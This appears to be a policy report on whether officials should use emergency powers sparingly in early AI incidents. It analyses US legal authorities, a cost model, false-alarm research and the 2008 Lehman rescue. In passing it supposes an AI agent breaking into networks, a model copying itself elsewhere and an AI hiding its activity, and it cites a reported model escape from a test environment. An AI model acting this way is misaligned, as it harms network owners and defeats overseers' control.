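# Should officials use emergency powers sparingly in early AI incidents to keep them for a worse crisis?

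## The argument for holding back and the powers at stake

An emergency authority is a legal power to act faster or further than ordinary law allows, for a limited time or purpose. Most governments have several. Health officials can close buildings, central banks can lend to firms they would normally turn away, and presidents can freeze foreign property. The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin describe such powers as fit only for extraordinary circumstances, and object that US presidents can now invoke many of them almost at will (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026). Governments can also lose some or all of an emergency power, which this report calls curtailment. A legislature can repeal the power or let it expire, a court can narrow it, and in some US states voters can cut it back at the ballot box.

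Officials dealing with AI now face that risk. In June 2026 a US export control order led the AI company Anthropic to take two of its models offline. Axios concluded in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that the US government now had the power and willingness to stop a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence), but no clear answer on who should make that decision or on what evidence.

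Suppose the next incident is modest. An AI agent has broken into a few companies' networks and copied some files. An official could order the developer to shut the model down, and she thinks this would do some good. She also thinks that the developer would sue, that its customers would complain to Congress, and that officials might lose the power as a result. If a far worse emergency arrives two years later, her successor may be unable to order a shutdown. Restraint means not using a power, or using less of it, so that it remains available later.

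The break-in is an early incident because it does limited harm and comes before any catastrophe. The worse crisis is a later AI emergency that does much more harm. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a paper that discusses China's emergency planning, puts the threshold for an AI catastrophe at dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

### Which powers, and who can take them away

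Congress has not passed a law for shutting down a dangerous AI model. Even the review of new frontier models that President Trump set up by executive order in June 2026 is voluntary, as the law firm Spencer Fane notes. Officials therefore borrow powers from other fields. The Center for American Progress, in *The White House Chapter*, names federal contracts and grants, the Defense Production Act (DPA) and sanctions law as candidates. Export controls and state governors' powers are also candidates.

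| Power | What officials could do with it | Who can take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Require a license before a company gives foreigners access to a model. An "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department imposes this on one company at once, without public rulemaking. | Congress, by amending the statute; courts, within narrow limits |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Make companies put government contracts first; pay or lend to expand production | Congress, by amending the act or letting it expire; courts |
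| Sanctions law (the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, IEEPA) | Freeze property and block transactions, once the president declares an emergency over a largely foreign threat | Congress, by ending the emergency or amending the act; courts |
| Procurement bans | Stop agencies, and sometimes their contractors, from using a company's products | Courts; Congress; a later administration |
| State emergency powers | Suspend state rules, direct state agencies, order closures | State legislatures and courts; in some states, voters |

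The DPA is the easiest of these powers to lose, because it expires if Congress does nothing. It has always had an expiry clause, although a few provisions are exempt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Most of it lapsed in October and November 2025. A clause in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the next expiry from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The clause was part of a stopgap funding law that passed the Senate 90-6 and the House 370-48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Those margins are weak evidence of support for the DPA, because lawmakers were voting to keep the government open.

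Title I of the act concerns the order in which companies fill contracts, so it would help a government that needed computing capacity or urgent repairs more than one that needed a model switched off.

Sanctions law works through the National Emergencies Act of 1976. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers*, declaring an emergency under the act gives the president access to nearly 150 separate statutory powers. The emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end it sooner, but in practice needs either the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. When President Trump declared an emergency in 2019 to pay for a border wall, both chambers voted to end it, and he vetoed the resolution. Courts have been more effective. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the main sanctions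 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), does not authorize tariffs, after Trump had used it to impose them on most countries.

A procurement ban can also end up in court, as happened after the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February 2026. The Brennan Center recounts the dispute.

According to *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier, 2024), the legal and social bases for sweeping action by governors eroded in many states during COVID-19, while many legislatures gained authority. Pennsylvania's voters, for example, amended their constitution in 2021 so that a governor's disaster declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Thirty-five state constitutions also have Cold War "continuity of government" provisions that give legislatures emergency powers of their own. Legislatures have rarely invoked them, so nobody knows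 exactly how far they reach or whether an AI emergency would trigger them.

### The argument in five premises

The case for restraint rests on five claims.

1. A graver crisis is likely enough to plan for.
2. Officials would need the same power in that crisis.
3. Using the power on the early incident makes curtailment more likely.
4. Holding back makes curtailment less likely.
5. The harm accepted now is smaller than the loss to expect later without the power.

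No official or scholar seems to have made this argument explicitly about AI. Its parts come from finance and public health, where officials have had to decide how freely to hand out rescues and how early to impose restrictions. In the AI debate, *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, comes closest. It warns that fear of catastrophic AI risk could normalize emergency powers before any emergency occurs. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono 2026), by another Cato writer, similarly calls for limits on the government's power to sanction AI companies. Both writers would welcome less use of emergency powers, but they fear that the government will have too much power, while the argument for restraint starts from the fear that it will have too little in a worse crisis.

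Any of the five claims could be false. A worse crisis might be very unlikely, or so distant that lawmakers will have rewritten the relevant statutes several times before it comes. In either case, officials would have little reason to save their powers for it.

Even if a worse crisis is likely, it might call for a different tool. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, notes that a switch-off power applies fully only to hosted models, which run on the vendor's own service. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, because anyone can download its files. If the worse crisis comes from an open-weight model or a foreign developer, an official who held back against an American company this year will have saved a power of little use.

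The American record mostly contradicts the claim that using emergency powers leads Congress to curtail them. Canaparo and Larkin (2023), in *The Constitution and Emergencies*, write that presidents of both parties have abused these powers and that one Congress after another has refused to cut them off. Healy (2024) told a Senate committee that Congress "proved powerless" to stop the border-wall spending. The testimony also cites President Biden's attempt to cancel student debt under a law for soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Supreme Court struck down that attempt in 2023. Together with the tariff ruling, that decision suggests a narrower claim, that courts curtail a power when a president stretches it far beyond its evident purpose. If so, how well a power fits the incident matters more than how often officials use it, and a well-fitting order on an early incident may carry little risk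 of curtailment.

Restraint may not preserve emergency powers. The DPA can expire because of a budget dispute unrelated to AI. Lawmakers may also be angrier about harm that officials allowed than about an order that officials gave. Officials who save a power also cannot choose who uses it next. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) describes a "tradition of self-restraint" among earlier presidents, who rarely declared emergencies outside sanctions law, and did so after sudden events such as the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. Trump broke with that tradition in 2019, when he used the power his predecessors had left alone to pursue a project that Congress had repeatedly declined to fund.

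The last claim fails if the early harm is large or still growing, or if the power would achieve little in the worse crisis. For instance, an order is much less useful after a model has copied itself elsewhere than before.

### What "preserving a tool" can mean

Officials who talk about keeping a tool in reserve may have any of five things in mind, and these wear out in different ways.

Legal authority ends all at once, through a vote, a court ruling or an expiration date, and restoring it requires a new law. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress renewed only three of the Defense Production Act's seven titles in 1953. It let the powers to requisition property, control wages and prices, settle labor disputes and restrict consumer and real estate loans expire. The Korean War was winding down, so this is weak evidence of a backlash. But the act still has only those three titles, which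 shows how lasting a lapse can be.

An emergency power can lose political support even if the statute doesn't change. When President Biden relied on the DPA in an executive order on AI, an opinion article in The Hill, *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn't intelligent*, called it an abuse of a war powers law. Such criticism doesn't remove the power, but it makes the power politically harder to use again. Support also depends heavily on who is in office, and a change of administration can restore support that no amount of restraint would have won back.

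Compliance, the willingness of people and companies to follow emergency orders, declines as the burden of the orders grows and as people suspect that earlier ones were pointless. It is part of the "social bases" that Frazier's 2024 article describes as eroding under the governors. A governor may still have the power to close businesses but find that fewer owners comply.

An official needs credibility as well as compliance. Companies and foreign governments have to believe her account of the danger and her promises about what will happen if they cooperate. The government presented its evidence for the June order only verbally. After the order, Maldonado warned that companies may become less open about vulnerabilities if their openness leads to a recall. Holding back can also damage credibility, because an official who announces grave dangers every few months and never acts on them will have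 trouble persuading anyone when a real one comes.

Using a tool can also reduce policy room, meaning how much further the tool can go. A central bank that has cut interest rates almost to zero has little left to cut. The DPA has a similar limit because its financial incentives depend on money. Congress set aside $1 billion for them in 2025, to last until September 2027. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists awards including up to $425 million for coal-fired power plants, $75 million for a coal export terminal, $50 million for transmission lines and $42 million for a gas pipeline. These total as much as $592 million, which is no longer available for an AI emergency unless Congress adds more.

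Of the five, only policy room automatically shrinks with use. Shutdown orders don't draw on a limited supply, so an official can sign a second as easily as the first. The effects on law, support, compliance and credibility depend on how other people react, and they may react well. An order that visibly stops an attack could strengthen all four.

### The case for acting early

The early incident and the graver crisis may be two stages of one event, though the five premises treat them as separate. If the agent that copied some files this month is still running, or if its developer is about to release a stronger model with the same flaw, stopping the agent or the release now may prevent the catastrophe, and an official who waits is saving her power for a crisis she could have avoided. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) warns that a catastrophe caused by AI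 could go unnoticed until nobody can stop it. An official who holds back must be able to recognize the worse crisis in time to act. She can watch daily figures during a bank run or an epidemic, but she may have nothing comparable for an AI system that hides what it is doing.

Using an emergency power can also reveal problems with it. In June 2026, an order aimed at foreign users forced Anthropic to switch the models off for everybody, including Americans, because it could not verify its users' nationality in real time. Officials are better off discovering such a problem in a small incident than in a large one. They could learn some of the same lessons from drills with less disruption, but a drill would not show how a court or an angry customer responds.

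The third reason is that an early use, or just an early scare, can lead lawmakers to write a better power instead of curtailing the existing one. Maldonado wants Congress to respond to the June order with a statute that sets capability thresholds, gives companies written notice and a chance to appeal, and puts narrow remedies ahead of global shutdowns. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, has also called for "well-defined government response capabilities" before the next major incident. In July 2026 lawmakers announced a bill for a shutdown power two days after OpenAI disclosed that a model had escaped its test environment, according to SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a 'kill switch' after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026). This example supports the point only in part, because the incident itself prompted the bill and no official had used a power in response to it.

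Clear limits may make early use of emergency powers safer, because opponents have less reason to abolish a power that is limited. In an exchange hosted by the Yale Journal on Regulation, the legal scholars Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos propose a test courts could use to judge emergency measures in stable democracies, provided that judges actively review the measures and sunset clauses end them.

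Lawmakers can also narrow a power and strengthen it in the same bill. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0. The president now has wide discretion to use Title I of the Defense Production Act, and the bill would limit that use to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. It would also extend the act for five years and let the act's fund hold up to $2 billion in unspent money, up from $750 million. Officials who feared losing the power would lose some discretion under the bill, but they would have a more durable and better-funded power for a worse crisis.

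## A calculation of when holding back pays

An official can turn the five premises into a single comparison. To decide whether to order a shutdown after the break-in, she needs four quantities.

- *a* is the harm that the order would avert now, minus any harm that the order itself does.
- *A* is the harm that the same power would avert in the graver crisis.
- *p* is the chance that the graver crisis comes while the power still exists, ignoring any effect of her own decision.
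- *D* is how much using the power now, compared with holding back, raises the chance that officials lack it in that crisis.

Acting gains *a*. It also has an expected cost of *p* × *D* × *A*, because the early order does damage later only if the crisis comes in time and the order is the reason officials no longer have the power. So holding back pays only if

*a* < *p* × *D* × *A*.

The numbers below are only an illustration. Nobody seems to have estimated these quantities for an AI power.

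### The threshold

To get *p*, treat the crisis and the loss of the power as a race. Suppose the graver crisis arrives at a steady yearly rate *m*, and the power lapses for unrelated reasons, such as a budget dispute, at a yearly rate *r*. In any short stretch of time the chance of a crisis is proportional to *m* and the chance of a lapse is proportional to *r*. When one of the two finally happens, the chance that it is the crisis is therefore *m*'s share of the total:

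*p* = *m* / (*m* + *r*).

Suppose *A* is 100 and *D* is 0.3, so one early use adds 30 percentage points to the risk that officials will lack the power in the crisis. Suppose also that *r* is 0.25, so the power lasts four years on average.

| Yearly rate of the graver crisis (*m*) | Average wait | *p* | Hold back only if *a* is below | If *a* = 10, hold back only if *D* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
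| 0.05 | 20 years | 0.17 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 4 years | 0.5 | 15 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 0.67 | 20 | 0.15 |

People who expect a crisis soon have more reason to hold back, because the power is less likely to lapse before they need it. But raising *m* tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5, only quadruples the threshold, which would not exceed 30 even if a crisis were certain to come before the power lapsed.

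The last column is easier to use than the threshold. If the average wait for the crisis is twenty years, an official facing an incident with *a* = 10 should hold back only if she thinks one order would raise the risk of losing the power by more than 60 percentage points. An increase that large is hard to believe, given how seldom Congress has taken emergency powers away. If the average wait is two years, the increase only has to exceed 15 points, which is much more plausible for an order that cuts off millions of customers.

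As most people would expect, the argument for restraint is strongest for incidents that do very little damage compared with the crisis the official is worried about. Let one unit be $50 million, so that *A* is $5 billion, and suppose that a shutdown after the break-in would save $20 million. Then *a* is 0.4, and holding back is the better choice if *D* exceeds about 0.024, even with the twenty-year wait. An official could reasonably fear a rise of two or three percentage points from almost any controversial order.

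Some lapses are short, like the Defense Production Act's in 2025, so *r* should count only lapses that would last until the crisis. This lowers *r*, which favors restraint.

The second complication weakens the case for restraint. If there is an even chance that another official will soon use the power on some other modest incident, with the same political result, holding back today removes only half of the added risk. *D* falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and the lowest threshold in the table falls from 5 to 2.5.

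The harm from restraint also adds up over several incidents. Suppose the threshold is 5, three incidents come before the crisis, each with *a* = 3, and all the political damage comes with the first use of emergency powers. An official who holds back in all three accepts 9 units of harm to avoid an expected loss of 5, even though restraint seems right for each incident taken alone.

### When acting early changes what comes later

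The comparison so far leaves out any later harm that an early order prevents. If *b* is the expected amount of that harm, acting is worthwhile once *a* + *b* reaches *p* × *D* × *A*. For example, *b* is 3 if the order reduces by ten percentage points the chance of a later attack that would do 30 units of harm. With a threshold of 5, acting is then worthwhile once *a* reaches 2. Some economists use similar reasoning to argue for cutting interest rates early when little room to cut remains.

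The case for restraint is stronger if the later crisis is a catastrophe, because *A* is then enormous. If *A* is 10,000 and the average wait is twenty years, the official should hold back in an incident with *a* = 10 whenever *D* exceeds 0.006, which is less than one percentage point. But *b* can grow as well. Unless the saved power would stop the catastrophe completely, an early order that makes the catastrophe slightly less likely prevents a great deal of expected harm. The harm from the early incident itself then hardly matters, and the official has to judge whether her order would do more to prevent the catastrophe or to weaken the response to it.

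If *D* is zero, early use does not endanger the power, and the official should act whenever the order does more good than harm. *D* can also be negative, if early use makes officials more likely to have the power later, for instance because lawmakers respond by writing a clearer statute. With *D* at −0.1, the threshold is about −1.7 for the twenty-year wait and −6.7 for the two-year wait. The official would then be right to act even if the order did slightly more harm than good in the incident itself.

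The same thing happens if inaction angers people. *D* is the risk that officials would lack the power after using it, minus the risk that they would lack it after holding back. Suppose these risks are 0.4 and 0.1, which gives the 0.3 in the table. If public anger at a preventable disaster raised the second risk to 0.5, *D* would be −0.1.

Responses to volcanoes provide some evidence that people judge inaction more harshly than unnecessary action. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* (2026) describes an evacuation at La Soufrière in the Caribbean in 1976–77 that was later seen as justified, even though no major eruption followed. Failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand drew lasting criticism. These are only four cases, and criticizing an agency is much less severe than voting to strip it of a power.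 Still, they are enough that an official has to argue that *D* is positive rather than assume it.

### Crying wolf as a cost-loss problem

*D* can also describe a power that survives but works less well. If an unpopular early order made a later one only 70 percent as effective, the expected loss would be the same as from a 30 percent chance of repeal. Meteorologists have long studied this version of the problem, because people may ignore an important warning if forecasters warn too often.

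Forecasters' standard rule is to warn whenever the probability of an event exceeds *C*/*L*, where *C* is the cost of taking precautions and *L* is the loss they would prevent. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who run to the flock each lose an hour's work worth $10, so *C* is $60. A wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, so *L* is $600. The boy should shout if he thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance of a wolf. As many as nine in ten of his shouts could then be false alarms, but the villagers stopped coming after two or three.

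Roulston and Smith then build the villagers' impatience into the model. Write *w* for the lowest probability at which the forecaster issues a warning, and *q* for the chance that people act on it. A low *w* produces more false alarms, so the model makes compliance depend on it:

*q* = *w*^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how intolerant people are of false alarms. If λ is zero, everyone always complies and the old rule holds. If it is higher, the forecaster faces a trade-off, because raising *w* leaves some real events without a warning but makes people more likely to act on the warnings they get.

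In the simplest case, λ is 1, every forecast probability is equally common and precautions cost almost nothing. The average cost is lowest when the warning threshold *w* is 1/√3, or about 58 percent, whereas the standard rule would have the forecaster warn at almost any probability. The UK Met Office was then using a threshold of 60 percent for its early warnings of severe weather, which would look far too high under the standard rule. In another case, the cost-loss ratio is 0.01 and people are only mildly intolerant, with λ at about 0.2. Raising the threshold from the standard 0.01 to the best value, about 0.30, increases compliance from roughly 40 percent to 79 percent and cuts the average cost by more than half.

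This is a respectable mathematical argument for holding back, but it supports a narrower kind of restraint than the official is considering. In the model, compliance falls after false alarms but not after warnings that prove correct, so an order that stops a real intrusion would not reduce it. This gives her a reason to demand stronger evidence before she acts, but no reason to let a confirmed incident pass because a worse one may come.

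The benefit also almost disappears in conditions that resemble an AI catastrophe. When confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, a higher threshold cuts the average cost by less than 5 percent, because people act only on near-certain warnings, which hardly ever come.

Roulston and Smith also suggest a way to avoid the trade-off. A forecaster who publishes probabilities and leaves the decision to others does not need to adjust the forecast to suit the audience. An agency could similarly protect the credibility of its estimates of an AI danger by publishing them separately from any decision to issue an order.

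### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Researchers have tested the cry-wolf effect most thoroughly on tornado warnings in the United States, where about three in four are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows. The strongest evidence for the effect is in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which compared casualties from more than 20,000 tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across areas with different shares of false alarms. With other factors held constant, areas where that share was one standard deviation higher had 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries.

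Those are large effects, but the same study gives little support for simply warning less often. False alarms and warning time had about equal effects on casualties, so Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters could not save lives by trading one kind of error for the other. *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2017) reports that US forecasters have since made such a trade by raising their threshold for warning, which reduced false alarms but led to more missed tornadoes and less time to take cover.

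*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) examines whether people ignore warnings, which casualty figures don't measure. The researchers interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. The coefficient implies that the odds of taking protective action were about 18 percent lower where the share of warnings that were false alarms was ten percentage points higher. Only 11 percent of the sample responded, and the researchers urge significant caution.

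Their respondents also had little idea how many false alarms there were. About 65 percent rated false alarms in their area as a 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of all warnings were false in most areas. People's impressions of the false-alarm ratio also didn't predict what they did. These findings don't fit well with the usual explanation, that people notice false alarms and lose faith in warnings. Something else about the counties with high false-alarm ratios may account for part of the result.

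A larger study, Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect* (2019), surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that the actual false alarm ratio in a respondent's county did not predict whether that person had taken protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, with the odds rising by about one percent for each percentage point in the ratio they perceived. The average actual ratio was about 87 percent, and for roughly 30 percent of respondents every warning in their county over five years had been false. With so many people near the maximum, even this large sample provides little evidence about what happens when false alarms go from occasional to frequent.

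Results from Japan are just as mixed. Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties*, studied 127 municipalities hit by the 2018 floods. Places with higher false-alarm ratios had more deaths, injuries and property losses, while places with more missed floods did not. But the ratios were available only for whole prefectures, so the 127 municipalities shared only four values. The ratios also came from the 2018 floods and served as a proxy for people's earlier experience.

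Two Japanese surveys had different results on whether people who perceive more false alarms are less likely to protect themselves from floods. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* (Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi, 2025) found no significant effect among 419 residents of Chiba Prefecture during a tropical storm in 2023. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* (Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues, 2026) found that people in Kyushu who perceived more false alarms were less likely to evacuate. The effect was weaker among those who felt pleased or at ease when a flood did not arrive.

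These findings are consistent with a small or moderate effect that varies from place to place. The effect probably also depends on how officials handle the false alarm. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023) advises that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning. Missed events may also reduce trust. In an online survey by Ripberger and colleagues, summarized by Kotani and colleagues, Americans who perceived more false alarms or more missed tornadoes had less trust in the National Weather Service, and people with less trust were less willing to act on future warnings.

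Compliance can also fade when the alarms are accurate. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, used location data from 17 million mobile devices to track movement after more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. People moved quickly to shelter at first but responded less as the war went on, and false alarms did not explain the change. The response was weakest where people had recently spent a long time under alert. The study estimates that 8 to 15 percent of the casualties observed later in the period would have been prevented if people had kept responding as strongly as they did at the start. If orders to AI companies work similarly, one that lasts for months could reduce later compliance more than several short ones.

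These studies may well not apply to companies, because a family deciding whether to go down to the basement has little in common with a company that has lawyers and is losing revenue every day. The studies cover only the part of *D* that comes from compliance. Evidence on how lawmakers, courts and voters curtail emergency powers has to come from past uses of those powers.

### Which numbers an official could know

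Roulston and Smith say some inputs to their model are easier to measure than others. Meteorologists can work out the spread of forecast probabilities from past forecasts, and economists can estimate the cost-loss ratio, but how compliance responds to false alarms is "poorly understood". An official dealing with AI has more trouble estimating these inputs because she has no long record of similar incidents.

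She can roughly estimate *a* by asking victims about their losses and the developer how many customers a shutdown would affect, although both have reasons to exaggerate. She can estimate *r* from expiry dates, past renewal votes and court rulings. These differ from one power to another, so a figure for the Defense Production Act would not apply to sanctions law.

The other four quantities are mostly guesses. *A* depends on which catastrophe she imagines and on whether the power would still work in it. *m* is a forecast of an event that has never happened. *b* requires a technical judgment about how the threat would develop without an order. *D* may be the hardest to estimate, because she will see only the result of the choice she makes. If she holds back and the power survives, she cannot tell whether it would have survived if she had used it.

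Because the formula multiplies three uncertain numbers, the uncertainty grows quickly. If *p* ranges from one-sixth to two-thirds, *D* from 0.05 to 0.3, and *A* from 50 to 500, the threshold runs from about 0.4 to 100, which is too wide a range to guide anyone. A more practical approach is to start with the incident and work out how large *D* would have to be to justify holding back. An official who gets an answer of 60 percentage points can act without a precise estimate of *D*. If the answer is two or three points, she would need better evidence about *D* than these studies provide.

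## Lehman Brothers in 2008: a rescue withheld amid anger at bailouts

Financial officials faced a similar choice in September 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers ran out of cash. They had a suitable emergency power, but they had already used it that year to rescue another investment bank, and that rescue had angered many in Congress. The power was Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress enacted in 1932 to let the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, lend to borrowers other than ordinary banks in an emergency. In 2008, the law set four conditions for such a loan (Federal Reserve, 2015): circumstances had to be "unusual and exigent", at least five members of the Fed's board had to vote for the loan, the borrower had to be unable to get enough credit from other banks, and the loan had to be secured to the satisfaction of the regional Reserve Bank making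 it.

### Bear Stearns and the "bazooka"

The Fed used Section 13(3) in March 2008 for Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five big US investment banks, after lenders stopped renewing its short-term loans. CNNMoney (2008) reported that JPMorgan Chase took Bear over with a promise of $29 billion in Fed financing.

Politicians of both parties attacked the deal. In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016), the economist Laurence Ball quotes Barney Frank, a liberal congressman, who called the money "ransom", and Jim Bunning, a conservative senator, who called the rescue "socialism". Paul Volcker, a former Fed chairman, said the rescue had taken the Fed to "the very edge of its lawful and implied powers". According to Time, officials at the Fed and the Treasury came to agree that any further bailouts should come from the Treasury, with Congress's approval.

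Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson then turned to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned mortgage companies with government charters, which were involved in 70 percent of new mortgages. In July he asked Congress for authority to lend to them and buy their shares until the end of 2009, with no dollar limit. Senators worried that this was a blank check. According to the hearing transcript, the Senate Banking Committee's *Recent Developments in U.S. Financial Markets and Regulatory Responses to Them* (2010), Paulson replied that someone with a squirt gun in his pocket may have to take it out, but "if you have got a bazooka and people know you have got it", you probably won't.

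The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Creditors run from a company because they fear it will be unable to pay the last to leave. If they believe the government will cover any shortfall, they have no reason to run, and the shortfall may never appear. A small backstop gives them a reason to run, because they can work out when it will be exhausted and try to get out first.

This argument favors having a large power and not needing to use it, which is easy to confuse with restraint. The power deters only if people expect the official to use it when necessary. An official who tries to placate lawmakers by announcing that she won't use it gives up the deterrent.

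Congress granted the authority that month, but Paulson still ended up using it. *Bernanke, Paulson defend rescue plan* (Dimsdale, 2008) reported that Fannie's shares fell 27 percent and Freddie's 26 percent on the day of his remark. Share prices are a poor test of his argument, since the plan was meant to reassure creditors, and a rescue can leave shareholders with very little. The government's takeover of both companies on September 7, less than eight weeks after his remark, was a better test. Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, recalled that the reaction to the takeover made the anger over Bear Stearns "look mild".

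### The weekend of September 12 to 14

Lehman had lost heavily on real estate and, like Bear, depended on short-term loans. Its lenders withdrew in the week of September 8. On Thursday evening, September 11, Paulson told Geithner, Fed chairman Ben Bernanke and others on a conference call that Lehman would get no public money.

*In Fed We Trust*, by the journalist David Wessel, quotes Paulson as saying on the call, "I'm being called Mr. Bailout. I can't do it again." Ball repeats this quote, and similar versions appear in Andrew Ross Sorkin's *Too Big to Fail* and in the memoir of Geithner, who was on the call. Paulson's memoir confirms his position but leaves out the phrase. So does the official account of the bankruptcy, the chapter *September 2008* in the report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis. The chapter includes an email that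 Paulson's chief of staff, Jim Wilkinson, sent two days before the call. "I just can't stomach us bailing out lehman," he wrote, adding that it would be horrible in the press.

On Friday evening Paulson gathered the heads of the big Wall Street firms at the New York Fed and told them to find a private solution. By Saturday night they seemed to have one. The British bank Barclays would buy Lehman without its worst assets, and the other firms would finance those. The deal collapsed on Sunday morning because the New York Fed wanted Barclays to guarantee Lehman's obligations until the sale closed, and the British regulator would not waive a rule requiring a shareholder vote on such a guarantee. Paulson appealed to Alistair Darling, the British finance minister, who refused to help.

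That Sunday the Fed also made it easier for investment banks to borrow by widening the range of collateral they could pledge at the Primary Dealer Credit Facility (PDCF), a lending program it had opened after Bear's collapse. But of Lehman's businesses, it let only the New York brokerage borrow there, and only against assets the brokerage had held on Friday. Lehman's London brokerage could not get the cash it needed for Monday, and the parent company filed for bankruptcy at 1:45 that morning.

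The insurer AIG was also running out of cash, and officials had been refusing to help it since September 9. On Monday Paulson told reporters that the talks about AIG had nothing to do with a government loan. Geithner changed his mind after a conference call at 3 a.m. on Tuesday, then persuaded Paulson. Later that day the Fed agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion and the government took a stake of about 80 percent, according to Euromoney's *Paulson's Tarp was not his first half-baked plan*. The loan ended the policy of no public money after less than five days.

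### Could the Fed have lent to Lehman?

Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson say they had no choice, because Lehman lacked the collateral for a loan big enough to save it. Bernanke told the Commission that rescuing Lehman would have meant breaking the law.

Bernanke had given Congress a different explanation on September 23, 2008. He said the Fed and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds" because investors had had time to protect themselves. He first mentioned inadequate collateral two weeks later. Ball searched the record of officials' discussions before the bankruptcy and found little about Lehman's collateral and nothing about legal obstacles. When the Commission asked Bernanke for the size of the shortfall in dollars, he did not give a figure.

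In the Miller Center's *Financial Crisis of 2008 Oral History*, Paulson explains the change of story by saying that he and Bernanke could not admit that the government was powerless to save an investment bank, because Morgan Stanley and then Goldman Sachs would have been next. That is a good reason for Bernanke to have been evasive on September 23, but it doesn't explain why officials left so little trace of the problem in their private discussions earlier that month.

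Ball also did the arithmetic on Lehman's balance sheet. The company reported about $600 billion in assets and $572 billion in liabilities. Other firms thought it had overvalued the assets by $15 billion to $30 billion, so Ball puts both sides at roughly $570 billion. But $115 billion of the liabilities was unsecured long-term debt, which Lehman did not have to repay for at least a year. Even if every other creditor had demanded payment at once, Lehman would have needed to borrow

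$570 billion − $115 billion = $455 billion,

and it would have had $570 billion of assets to pledge.

Ball thinks $88 billion would have been enough to keep Lehman open for weeks or months. Lehman had at least $131 billion in assets of the kinds the PDCF accepted.

These margins are less safe than they look, because the Fed would have been lending against assets whose prices were falling. In the extreme case, a fall of about 20 percent would have wiped out the surplus. The smaller loan is easier to defend, since the collateral could have lost about a third of its value before it was worth less than the loan. Ball says the Fed took greater risks elsewhere. It accepted shares in private insurance companies, which were very hard to value, as part of the security for its AIG loan.

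The law was also looser than Bernanke's account implies. It did not require a borrower to be solvent, with assets that exceed its debts. The Fed's general counsel, Scott Alvarez, concluded that insisting on full security would "undermine the very purpose" of Section 13(3). A court was also unlikely to intervene. A legal scholar quoted in Equitable Growth's *Lehman Brothers Once Again…* sees "no obvious hook for judicial review" in the provision and calls the idea that it barred a loan "pure spin", though another scholar in the same exchange disagrees.

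Most replies to Ball concern whether a loan would have worked. Paulson says nobody in the markets thought Lehman was viable, that potential buyers expected losses of tens of billions of dollars beyond its equity, and that lenders would have kept leaving until a strong buyer guaranteed its debts. Bernanke says the Fed would have been lending into a run and that taxpayers would have lost tens of billions. In Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, two colleagues of Ball's doubt that Lehman was solvent, that the Fed could lend to an insolvent firm, and that a loan would have limited the crisis.

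Ball has the stronger legal argument, though the practical one is much closer. He can show that a loan would have bought time, perhaps enough for Barclays to hold its vote or for Lehman to wind itself down over six months, but he can't show that either would have happened.

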